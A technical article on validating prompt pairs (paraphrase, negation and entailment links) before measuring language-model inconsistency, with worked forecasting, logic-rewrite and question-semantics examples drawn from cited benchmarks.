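# Deciding which prompts are logically equivalent before scoring a model for inconsistency

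## What a consistency test measures and what its pairs assume

A consistency test asks a language model two or more related questions and checks whether the answers contradict each other. The questions may mean the same thing, one may be the negation of the other, or a yes to one may guarantee a yes to the other. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and the same bill a 60% chance of failing, at least one number is wrong, and a tester can tell without knowing anything about the bill. Researchers test many groups of questions, usually pairs, and report the share with contradictory answers as an inconsistency rate.

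That rate measures inconsistency only if the questions are related in the way the tester assumes. Two questions that look like rewordings of each other can have different correct answers, and a model that answers both correctly will then look inconsistent. So the tester has to decide which pairs belong in the test before scoring the model.

### Scoring without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare answers with an answer key, but often no key exists. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any mechanism that can tell a right output from a wrong one. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard workaround, metamorphic testing, which checks relations among several runs of a program instead of checking any single output. Consistency tests apply this idea to language models.

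In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) chose three tasks where correct answers are hard to obtain. Chess engines evaluate positions better than any human who could check them. Forecasts concern events that have not happened yet. In bail decisions, nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have offended again, and people disagree about the right decision anyway. Their stock example was the 2026 football World Cup, then three years away. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can say which.

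The problem persists in better models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems that compete with expert humans but still break elementary rules of probability. When a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered questions and their negations, the squared error on the sum of the two probabilities averaged 0.047, equivalent to missing the correct total of 1 by about 0.22.

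If the pair is sound, a failed check shows that something is wrong, but a passed check shows much less. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks. A tester who wants to know a model's accuracy as well as its consistency has to measure the two separately.

### The two relations in a check

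Paleka and colleagues define a consistency check as a pair of relations. R is a relation among questions, S is a relation among the answers, and the check asserts that R implies S:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

F is the forecaster, which assigns each question a probability between 0 and 1. The implication must hold however events turn out, and for any correct set of forecasts. Most of what follows uses only three checks, in which P and Q are yes-or-no questions.

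| Check | R, the relation between the questions | S, the relation between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q is true exactly when P is false | F(P) + F(Q) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P and Q are true in exactly the same cases | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | whenever P is true, Q is true | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |

Fluri and colleagues test negation by pairing a question on whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 with one on whether they will hold half or fewer. Yuan and colleagues illustrate consequence with a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote and so has also won by at least 1%. The first outcome therefore cannot be more probable than the second. This one-way relation is called entailment. Paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, which makes the prompts equivalent.

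Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, most of which involve three or four questions at once. Results on one check do not carry over to another, so an inconsistency rate applies only to the particular mix of checks used to compute it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the same checks to compare a small model before and after training on forecasting questions. The average paraphrase violation fell by a third, while the average negation violation rose by 46%.

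S is easier to apply than R. A few lines of code can evaluate S because it concerns numbers, but R concerns meaning, so a person, a rule or another model has to decide whether it holds. Each such decision is called a link, meaning a judgement that two prompts stand in a given relation and may go into the test.

### History: from ParaRel to forecasting

The early benchmarks dealt with facts. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 factual relations. A consistent model should name the same network after "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on". BERT-large, a standard model of the time, gave matching answers on about 61% of pattern pairs. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 100% on consistency and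 23% on accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues left out relations with several right answers, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one place and Bulgaria in another has not contradicted itself. Some such cases remained. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found a games console listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo, among many other duplicates. Their cleaned version has 21,830 facts, down from 23,097.

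In *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) built a benchmark of 19 test cases that adds, among others, symmetric consistency (swapping two inputs should not change the answer where order is irrelevant) and transitive consistency (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). They generated paraphrases with a commercial rewriting tool and kept those that three crowd workers rated, on average, at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. This filter is sensible, but prompts rated as similar can still have different correct answers.

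Fluri and colleagues then applied the method to questions whose answers nobody could grade. GPT-4 gave answers more than 0.2 apart on 12.5% of their sets of paraphrased forecasting questions. That model is long out of date, but researchers still use the check in almost the same form.

### One pair, from prompt to score

Paleka and colleagues collected the question "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" from the forecasting site Metaculus. A paraphrasing step might turn it into "Will SpaceX put humans on the Martian surface before the start of 2030?" Any landing that settles one question also settles the other, so the tester pairs them as paraphrases.

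The model receives each question separately, so its answer to one cannot influence its answer to the other. The simplest prompt in the paper describes the model as "an informed and well-calibrated forecaster" and requires it to respond with a number between 0 and 1 and nothing else. Suppose the model returns 0.4 for the original question and 0.7 for the rewording.

S demands equal probabilities, and these are not equal. To say how far apart they are, Paleka and colleagues treat the two numbers as prices in a betting market and compute the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens on Mars. For a paraphrase pair the formula is

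V = −2 ln( √(F(P)·F(Q)) + √((1 − F(P))·(1 − F(Q))) )

With 0.4 and 0.7, the square roots are about 0.529 and 0.424, which sum to 0.953, and V is about 0.095. The trader locks in that profit by moving both prices to 0.555. Paleka and colleagues fail a pair when V reaches 0.01, so this pair's V is more than nine times the threshold. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 would give a V of about 0.01.

If the second question is instead whether SpaceX will land people on Mars on or before 31 December 2030, and the answers stay at 0.4 and 0.7, the formula still gives 0.095 and the paraphrase check still fails. Yet the answers form a coherent forecast, with a 30% chance of a first landing during 2030. The two questions are different, since a first landing in June 2030 would make the correct answer no to the original question and yes to the new one.

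The record that Paleka and colleagues print for the Mars question has "before 2030" in its title, but its detailed criteria accept a landing "on or before December 31, 2030". The record illustrates their data format and is not part of a scored pair, but a paraphraser working from the title alone would produce a question whose deadline is a year earlier than the one in the criteria. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) defines a negation check as holding the world, the thing referred to and the time fixed across the pair, which guards against this kind of slip.

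### False, missed and wrongly typed links

The pair with two deadlines is a false link, because the relation the tester claimed for it does not hold. More exactly, it is a wrongly typed link. A landing before 2030 guarantees a landing by the end of 2030, so the pair is an entailment that someone recorded as an equivalence. If it were recorded as an entailment, the same answers would pass, because the probability given for the earlier deadline (0.4) is no greater than the one given for the later deadline (0.7).

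The opposite labeling error can hide inconsistencies. If the tester labels a true paraphrase pair as a consequence pair, the check flags a difference in only one direction, so answers of 0.4 and 0.7 can pass when they should fail. This is a good reason to keep equivalent pairs out of the consequence check, as Paleka and colleagues do when they verify their generated questions.

Some consistency tests are valid only when the model's first answer is correct. In BECEL's negation test, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, then judges again after the second sentence is negated. A consistent model should change its verdict. But if the model wrongly judged the original sentences different, it may then correctly judge the first sentence and the negated one different, and the test counts this as inconsistent. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) ran this test in *Consistency Analysis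 of ChatGPT*. When they counted only cases where ChatGPT judged the original pair correctly, its negation inconsistency on this task fell from 26.0% to 7.0%.

A missed link is the opposite error, a truly related pair that the method either failed to find or discarded. Missed links cause no false alarms, but they shrink the test. They can also skew it, because a strict method tends to keep near-copies and discard pairs with larger differences in wording, which a model may well answer inconsistently.

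Two standard measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of accepted links that are true, and recall is the share of truly related pairs that the method accepts. Suppose a collection holds 200 truly equivalent pairs, and a method accepts 180 pairs, of which 150 are truly equivalent. Its precision is 150/180, or 83%, and its recall is 150/200, or 75%. The false-link rate is the share of accepted links that are false, here 30/180, or 17%. Stricter rules for accepting a pair usually raise precision and lower recall.

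Even a small share of pairs wrongly treated as equivalent can change how models rank. *FormInv* (2026) reports that an audit of MathCheck, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, found four wrong paraphrases, 3.1% of those examined. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

### Four causes of a failed check

A check can fail for four reasons, and only one of them is what the tester set out to count.

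A model is really inconsistent when the link between the prompts is true, the answers are compared correctly, and the model still treats the same matter differently from one prompt to the next. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from stock forecasts. On 48 of 100 stock-days, one model's answers to 14 related questions let a trader lock in a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake. Rounding in the answers could have produced a profit of at most 0.005%, so it cannot explain the result.

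Random variation between samples is harder to dismiss. Many models give different numbers when asked the same question twice, so a gap between two paraphrases may be no larger than the gap between two runs of either one. Fluri and colleagues tested for this by asking the model the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of their strong paraphrase violations (gaps above 0.2). This is reassuring about large gaps in those models but is weak evidence about small ones. A tolerance such as the 0.01 threshold absorbs some of the noise, but separating the rest from real inconsistency requires repeated sampling.

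Mistakes in comparing the answers are a third cause. Under ParaRel's definition, a city and its country do not contradict each other as someone's birthplace, but the scoring uses exact matching. Hagström and colleagues noticed that the permitted answers for place of birth include both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that answers Glasgow to one wording and Scotland to another is therefore marked inconsistent, although the two answers are compatible. They found such overlapping answers in 12 of the 30 relations they kept.

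The remaining cause is the false link, where two prompts are paired as equivalent but differ in meaning. Jang and Lukasiewicz had ChatGPT write paraphrases and then tested it on them, and it changed its answer more than 10% of the time. They reasoned that either the paraphrases were bad or the model failed to recognize that the meaning was the same, and that "either case undermines its reliability." That is a fair judgment of a product, but it doesn't work as a measurement of inconsistency, because a model that changes its answer when the meaning has changed may be behaving as it should.

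In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models and checked 937 failures by hand. Only around 60% were real faults, and the rest were false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the work, attributes the problem to the ambiguity of language. Careful reading helps but does not remove that ambiguity. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases manually and still acknowledged that some might plausibly describe different events.

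All four causes look the same in the results file, as a pair of answers that do not fit together. Running the same prompt again can reveal random variation, and reading the two answers side by side can reveal a bad comparison. A false link can be found only by rereading the questions and checking whether their correct answers could ever violate the assumed link.

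## When two prompts are equivalent, and when one entails the other

A definition of how two prompts are related should be exact enough that two people who apply it to the same pair reach the same verdict. For yes/no questions, such a definition can be stated using only sets.

### Yes/no questions as sets of outcomes

To compare two yes-or-no questions, we can list every possible outcome in enough detail to settle both. We call this list Ω. A question's yes-set is the part of Ω in which its correct answer is yes. Two questions are equivalent if they have the same yes-set, and one entails the other if its yes-set lies inside the other's.

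Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, use this definition to compare contracts on prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. They write f(m) for the yes-set of a market m:

f(m₁) = f(m₂) when the markets are equivalent

f(m₁) ⊂ f(m₂) when m₁ entails m₂

Gebele and Matthes's reference market is on whether Donald Trump will be the next president elected in 2024. A market on Trump winning the 2024 presidential election is equivalent, because it resolves yes in exactly the same outcomes. A market on Trump receiving at least 300 Electoral College votes entails the reference market but isn't equivalent to it, since 270 votes are enough to win. A market on the Democrats winning the Senate has neither relation to the reference market, and Gebele and Matthes call it independent.

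Their "independent" category takes in everything left over, including negation pairs, whose yes-sets do not overlap and together fill Ω.

A coherent forecaster's answers must obey the rules in a check because the forecaster spreads a total probability of 1 over the outcomes in Ω, and the probability of a yes is the sum over the yes-set. Two prompts with the same yes-set therefore have the same probability of a yes. If one prompt's yes-set lies inside another's, its probability cannot be larger, and if two yes-sets split Ω between them, their probabilities sum to 1. These rules hold whatever the forecaster believes about the election.

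Whether two prompts are equivalent depends on which outcomes the tester includes in Ω. "Will Trump win?" and "Will Harris lose?" have the same yes-set if Trump and Harris are the only possible winners, but not if Ω also includes an outcome in which a third candidate wins.

### Four criteria, from strict to loose

Testers use "equivalent" for at least four standards, which differ in how many cases they leave in Ω. The table compares each example with the question "Did Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?"

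| Criterion | Cases in which the answers must match | Example that passes here but fails anything stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | Every case, whatever the non-logical words mean | Is it false that Trump did not win the 2024 US presidential election? |
| Word meaning | Every case that the meanings of the words allow | Was Trump the victor in the 2024 US presidential election? |
| Stated facts | Every case that fits facts written down beforehand | Did Harris lose the 2024 US presidential election? (Stated fact: either Trump or Harris won.) |
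| Same correct answer | Only the case that actually happened | Did the Republicans win a Senate majority in 2024? |

The loosest criterion cannot show that a model is inconsistent. A model that answers yes about Trump and no about the Senate has a fact wrong, but its two answers could have been true together. Test builders can adopt this criterion without noticing, because a script can easily pair up all the questions that share an entry in the answer key.

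Word meaning is the sensible default test for whether paraphrases are equivalent. A test based on logic alone is safer, but it accepts only pairs that differ in their grammar or in words like "not" and "or", and few real users reword questions that way.

A tester can use background facts to establish that one prompt entails another, but has to make sure that the model knows them. For example, winning 300 electoral votes entails winning the election because the threshold is 270. A model that doesn't know the threshold may give a higher probability to winning 300 votes than to winning the election simply because it lacks that fact. Stating the threshold in both prompts rules out this explanation.

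### Open questions

"Who is going to the party?" has no yes-set, because it is not a yes-or-no question. *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof's handbook chapter on the logic of questions, starts from three principles of the philosopher Charles Hamblin. The first is that an answer is a statement. The second is that the possible answers exclude one another and together cover every case. The third is that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer to it.

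On this view, a question divides Ω into blocks, one for each complete answer. If only John and Mary are invited, "Who is going?" has four blocks (both, only John, only Mary, neither) and "Is John going?" has two. Two questions are equivalent if they divide Ω into the same blocks. One question entails another if each block of the first fits inside a block of the second, so that any complete answer to the first also answers the second. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* gives the example that "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?" To be consistent, a model that lists John in answer to the first question must also answer yes to the second, which a tester can check.

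Groenendijk and Stokhof count "Is John going?" and "Is John not going?" as equivalent because both questions divide the possibilities in the same way, although a yes to one is a no to the other. A tester who applies this definition to yes/no questions must also record which answers correspond.

Entailment also changes when statements become questions. The statement that John and Mary are both going entails that John is going, but the question "Are John and Mary both going?" does not entail the question "Is John going?", because a no to the first doesn't settle whether John is going. The consequence check still works for this pair because it relies only on the yes-answers.

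Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering*, define entailment in the opposite direction. For them, question A entails question B if every answer to B is a complete or partial answer to A. They wanted to answer medical questions by finding similar ones that already had answers. For example, a 75-year-old who describes some personal history and asks for the latest news on ringing in the ears can use any answer to "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?" Someone looking for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman can use answers about cold medications in general.

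The two definitions agree about the party, because a full answer to who is going includes whether John is going. They disagree about the cold medications, because a full list of those that suit this woman does not establish which cold medications there are, so the first question fails Groenendijk and Stokhof's test. A model that recommends different products in the two cases may be giving good advice both times. The medical definition works well for finding useful answers, but a consistency test built from pairs labeled with it would include many pairs whose answers need not match.

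Other open questions, like the one about Greece's neighbours, have several right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* describes a later theory, inquisitive semantics, in which any statement that resolves the issue counts as an answer, even if it overlaps with other answers. Two such questions are equivalent if the same statements resolve both. A check on such a pair has to accept any two compatible answers, so it will catch far fewer errors.

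### Instructions and opinions

"Summarize this article in under 50 words" is neither true nor false, but a response either complies with it or does not. Groenendijk and Stokhof allow that a command's content can be the change it requires in the world. For a language model, that change is a response of a certain kind. Two instructions are therefore equivalent if exactly the same responses comply with both. One entails the other if every response that complies with the first also complies with the second, as "in under 40 words" entails "in under 50 words". Two compliant summaries may share hardly a sentence, so the test should compare compliance rather than wording.

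Equivalence is harder to define for questions of opinion. No fact settles whether Luna is a good name for a cat, so a definition based on correct answers doesn't apply. One substitute is to let Ω be the set of views that a reasonable person might hold, and a question's yes-set be the views whose holders would answer yes. "Is Luna a better name than Willow?" and "Is Willow a worse name than Luna?" are then equivalent.

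This works for simple comparisons but is less reliable when each prompt involves a different standard. Someone could consistently answer yes to "Is the death penalty wrong?" and no to the similar question "Should the courts abolish the death penalty?", because they might believe that only voters should abolish it.

### Deadlines, data sources and exceptions

Questions about the future usually come with detailed terms, which can differ even when two questions have the same title. Gebele and Matthes list three terms to compare: the source that settles the outcome, the cutoff time, and the rules for exceptions such as disputes and cancellations.

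In their example, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations often record different temperatures. If Central Park peaks at 89°F and LaGuardia at 91°F, the correct answer to "Will it reach 90°F?" is no on Kalshi and yes on Polymarket. On another day Central Park may be hotter, so neither question entails the other.

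Gebele and Matthes found this pair while matching markets among more than 100,000 events. They checked the markets labeled equivalent against the stated rules and, where possible, the actual outcomes. Only the weather pair failed these checks, and both the human annotator and the automated method had misclassified it. That is a good result, but comparing outcomes applies only the loosest of the four criteria. It reveals a false link only if the difference between the questions changed the outcome of one of them.

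Two questions with equal yes-sets can still differ in how they handle exceptions. Suppose a candidate dies, and one market refunds all bets while another settles as a no. The markets settle as yes in the same cases, but this case is void in the first and a no in the second. For questions like these, the tester has to compare the yes, no and void sets instead of only the yes-sets.

### Presupposition, negation, vagueness and ambiguity

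A question presupposes a statement if it has no true answer unless the statement is true. The encyclopedia entry's example is "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", which presupposes that the meeting took place. A forecaster might give a planned meeting a 60% chance of reaching a quorum, a 20% chance of falling short and a 20% chance of cancellation. The forecaster may then answer 0.6 when asked whether the meeting will have a quorum and 0.2 when asked whether it will lack one. These sum to 0.8, so a negation check reports an error where there is none. Starting both questions with "If the meeting takes place" solves the problem, because the coherent answers are then 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

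Negating a prompt can go wrong if the negation has the wrong scope, meaning that it applies to the wrong part of the sentence. The opposite of "Will every G7 country ratify the treaty?" is "Will at least one G7 country not ratify the treaty?" A careless rule might instead produce "Will every G7 country not ratify the treaty?", which many readers will take to mean that none will. If five of the seven ratify, the correct answer to both this question and the original is no.

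Antonyms raise a similar problem. Every living adult is either married or unmarried, but many are neither rich nor poor. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes/no questions in four ways and found models particularly prone to inconsistent answers when an antonym replaced a word. A result like that is evidence of inconsistency only where the two antonyms cover every case.

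Some effects of negation are too large to be explained only by prompt pairs that aren't quite equivalent. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave models questions about the ordinary meaning of words, each in nine variants. Adding a negation word to a request for agreement changed the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. But the evaluator still has to know what a yes means in each variant. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used "don't you agree" as one of five phrasings and acknowledged that it is ambiguous.

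When a prompt uses vague words, the set of outcomes that make the answer yes has no clear boundary. "Will inflation be high next year?" and "Will prices rise sharply next year?" have the same answer in clear cases, but at 4% inflation a careful person could answer yes to one and no to the other. Replacing both phrases with the same number removes the doubt, but the test then no longer covers the way people talk.

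An ambiguous question has more than one yes-set, or may not be a yes/no question. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", another example from the encyclopedia entry, can be read as a yes/no question or as a request for the name of the country. Rewording the question tends to select one of these readings unintentionally. The safe rule is to accept a pair only if the relation holds on every reading a sensible person might adopt, and to rewrite both prompts otherwise.

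### Equivalent wordings that carry different information

Even a pair with identical yes-sets is open to an objection from psychology. Research on framing studies how people choose differently when the same option is described in different words. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) gives the example of a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. The traditional view is that people whose choices change with the wording are being irrational.

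Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, reply that a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence. For example, people who call a glass half empty have often just seen it full. They call two frames *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker uses. They argue that choosing differently under two frames is irrational only if the frames are equivalent in this stronger sense.

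The objection is a good one for prompts that ask for advice. A user who writes "Is this mole harmless?" may be less worried than one who writes "Is this mole dangerous?", and a considerate reply might reassure one and urge the other to see a doctor. A tester who compares only the tone or the recommendations would count these two sound replies as inconsistent.

The argument that wording carries information is much weaker for forecasts, since the way a user phrases a question about Mars gives a model almost no information about rockets. Some systems should ignore wording even when it does carry information. For example, a defendant's bail should not depend on which of two equivalent phrases a clerk typed into the file. Fairness requires the same answer here, so the tester should report a failure as sensitivity to wording, not as a contradiction.

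To remove the leak, a tester can also say in both prompts that a coin toss decided the wording. The model then has no reason to infer anything from the choice of wording.

### Agreement-seeking questions

"Luna is the better choice, right?" is about the same thing as "Is Luna the better choice?", but "right?" shows which answer the user wants. Takayama and colleagues found that many models answer yes more often when a question is phrased to seek agreement. By Sher and McKenzie's argument, that could be a reasonable response to what the wording reveals.

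*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides evidence against that defense. Parikh gave 106 models 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat, and asked about both options in each decision to cancel out each model's own preference. If models were responding to the user's evident preference, their agreement should shift in the same direction whenever a user reveals one. Compared with the neutral question, "right?" lowered agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with a statistically significant drop in 35 models. Stating the preference openly ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and none of those 35 models agreed less than they did with the neutral question. Both prompts reveal the same preference, so the models seem to be reacting to the form of the sentence.

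Parikh also tried "maybe?" as a tag, and it drew 27 points more agreement than "right?" on average. Part of that gap comes from a change of meaning. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, and a model can agree that Luna might be better and that Willow might be better without contradicting itself. Parikh reduced this problem by asking "Should I go with Luna?" and adding the tags to the matching statement. The gap shrank to 21 points but still appeared in 103 of the 106 models, so the change of meaning probably explains only a minor part of it.

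The neutral questions were not interchangeable either. Models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. More than one name can be good enough to go with, so a yes to the second question doesn't imply a yes to the first. When the prompt named Willow as the alternative, agreement that Luna was the better choice fell to 31%. The measured effect of the tag "right?" ranged from about −1 to −17 points depending on which of these three questions served as the baseline, so someone who treated them as rewordings of one question could have reported almost any effect in that range.

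### Personality items

Personality questionnaires are a tempting source of prompt pairs because many of their statements sound alike. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models standard questionnaire items and asked how accurately each described them, on a five-point scale. They collected 38 pairs that should receive similar answers, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 that should receive opposite answers, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models did well on the similar pairs but poorly on the opposite ones.

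None of these example pairs meets even the word-meaning criterion. People can try to lead others and fail, and people who dislike leading may take charge in an emergency. Distrusting people and trusting what they say aren't exact opposites either, since someone may do neither, or may doubt people's motives while believing most of what they report. The items go together in most people because of human personality, not because of what the sentences mean.

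A smaller problem is that Sandhan and colleagues count a similar pair as consistent if both scores fall on the same side of 2.5, although the middle of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. A model that answers "neither accurate nor inaccurate" to everything therefore passes every similar pair and fails every opposite pair. The models chose that answer only two or three times in 120 items, so the effect on the published result is probably slight.

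Testers can still use pairs like these to test a different claim, that a model's answers go together as often as people's do. This requires a human comparison group and a correlation across many items, and no single pair of answers would count as a contradiction.

Sandhan and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword individual items and checked the results by hand. "Worry about things" became "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues". These rewordings are much closer to equivalent, but "anxiety" may suggest a medical condition to some readers, so a person who worries a little could reasonably rate that version lower.

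### What to write down before linking

Before accepting a pair, the evaluator should write down the claimed relation between the prompts, its direction, and which of the four criteria it meets. The entry should also list the facts, source, cutoff time and exceptions that both prompts share. For advice and opinions, it should explain why the answers ought to match even if the wording hints at what the user wants. The evaluator should write all this before seeing the model's answers, to avoid the temptation to call a pair equivalent when the model fails it and only loosely related when the model passes.

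An entry for the New York temperature might read: "The two questions are equivalent by word meaning. Both use the highest temperature recorded in Central Park on December 2, local time. If the station reports no reading, both are void. The answers must match however the user phrases the question." This entry excludes the LaGuardia version from the test, along with any version that doesn't name the station.

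## Building related prompts from rules, templates and formal logic

A tester can build equivalent prompts instead of searching for them. The tester takes one prompt, applies a change that logic guarantees will preserve the correct answer, and gives the model both versions. The relation between the prompts is therefore known in advance. But the guarantee applies only to logical formulas, and an error in translating them into English can produce prompts that aren't equivalent.

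### One example, from formulas to answers

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models judge an argument the same way after a logical rewrite. Each test case has premises and a conclusion. The correct answer is True if the premises entail the conclusion, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown otherwise. In the paper's introductory example, the premises are "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and the conclusion is "Tweety can fly".

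The tester begins by writing the premises and the conclusion as formulas, where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then":

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), Bird(Tweety) ⊢ Flies(Tweety)

The next step is to apply an equivalence. Contraposition turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", so the first premise becomes

∀x (¬Flies(x) → ¬Bird(x))

Both formulas rule out birds that cannot fly and nothing else, so they are true in exactly the same cases. In English, the new premise is "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." The other two sentences stay the same.

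The model then evaluates each version separately. The correct answer is True both times, because Tweety would not be a bird if it could not fly. A model that answers True to the original and Unknown to the rewrite fails the check.

Each of the full system's 20 rules rewrites a formula, renames its predicates or the individuals in it, rearranges the premises, or pads the conclusion. A language model translates the changed formulas back into English. Testers can add their own rules, and a second paper, *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), describes how the tool checks them. The tool tries each new rule on five sample cases and uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to compare the formulas before and after. It rejects the rule if any applicable case fails. This should catch gross errors, but five samples cannot prove that a rule is always safe.

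### Where the English loses the equivalence

Several common English constructions have a second reading that the formula does not share.

| Formula | English version | What a reader may also take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| not rain → match | The match goes ahead unless it rains. | If it rains, the match is off. |
| pass → study | You pass only if you study. | If you study, you pass. |
| not bird, or flies | Either it is not a bird or it flies. | Not both, so there are no bats. |
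| for every door there is a guard who watches it | A guard watches every door. | One guard watches all the doors. |

In the first row, the premises are "If it does not rain, the match goes ahead" and "It rains", and the question is whether the match goes ahead. The correct answer is Unknown, because the first premise covers only dry days. If the tester rewrites that premise as "The match goes ahead unless it rains", many people will answer no, which is a normal reading of the sentence. A model that also answers no fails the check because of the rewording.

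A deeper problem is that "if" in everyday English often does not behave like →. "If it rains, it won't rain hard" is a sensible remark, but its contrapositive, "If it rains hard, it won't rain," is not.

Contraposition cannot serve as a paraphrase check on conditional forecasts, because a conditional and its contrapositive can have different probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company attempts a Mars landing, and the probability of success if it makes an attempt is 0.5. The probability of no attempt if there is no success is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. A forecaster who gives 0.5 for the conditional and 0.95 for its contrapositive is therefore coherent.

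### A correct answer counted as a failure

In the one case that Zhou and colleagues print in full to show how renaming predicates confuses a model, the model's answers seem to be right. The original premises state that a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and that these are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. Other premises rule out the last two. The tested model correctly answered True to the conclusion that the summarizer was trained with supervised learning.

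The rewrite replaced the meaningful predicates with labels such as "Pre5". The training premise now means "anything used to train the summarizer is a machine learning algorithm". It doesn't establish that anything was used to train the summarizer, which the conclusion requires, so the correct answer is now Unknown. The tested model gave that answer and that reason, and the benchmark counted it as a failure.

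Renaming changes only labels, so the fact must already have been missing from the original formula. The rule was sound, but the formula did not match the English it came from.

Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 failures in their results. GPT-5.4 compared each rewritten case with its new formula and flagged 54, which people then checked, confirming four translation errors. The audit also found one error in reading a model's output, so the estimated share of false alarms is 1.4%, far below the roughly 40% that Cho and colleagues found in tests that edit the wording directly. The true share is probably higher than 1.4%, because people never checked the other 306 cases and the audit would miss errors like the one about the summarizer, where the rewritten sentence matches its formula perfectly.

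Overall, six models failed on between 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of 3,091 pairs. Rules that changed the conclusion or renamed symbols produced failures about a third of the time, and reordering the premises produced them 14.8% of the time. The figure for reordering is more trustworthy because reordering leaves every sentence unchanged.

Some of those failures may still be due to random variation. Zhou and colleagues used the least random setting wherever the model allowed it, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* notes that answers can vary even then, because of differences in hardware and software.

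### Measuring random variation as well

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, measured that variation directly. They generated multi-step logic problems and rewrote the rules in each one while keeping the facts and the question fixed. They used three equivalences:

- "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B".
- "A" becomes "it is not the case that not A".
- "Not both A and B" becomes "not A, or not B", with a matching rule for "neither".

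In the hardest version, a program picked one of the three at random for each reasoning step. GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of these problems. To see how much of this was chance, Liu and colleagues ran the original problems again and counted how often the answers changed. Every model changed its answers more often on the rewritten problems, by about 20 percentage points, so randomness explains only a minor part of the result.

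The rewritten problems may be harder, since accuracy fell by as much as 20 points. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared the mixed version with one that used only the first equivalence, which is also awkward to read. GPT-o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If difficulty were the main cause, most changes should go in one direction. This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the main cause of the changes between those two versions, but it may still explain much of the gap between the original and the mixed problems. Either way, differing answers count as inconsistent as long as the English is faithful to the formulas.

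Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell slightly.

### Whole sets of related questions

Some benchmarks group related questions and score the answers as a set. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets. One set might test whether a model accepts a conditional but rejects its contrapositive. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% of individual answers correct but only 46.7% of sets consistent. The gap between the two figures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across models.

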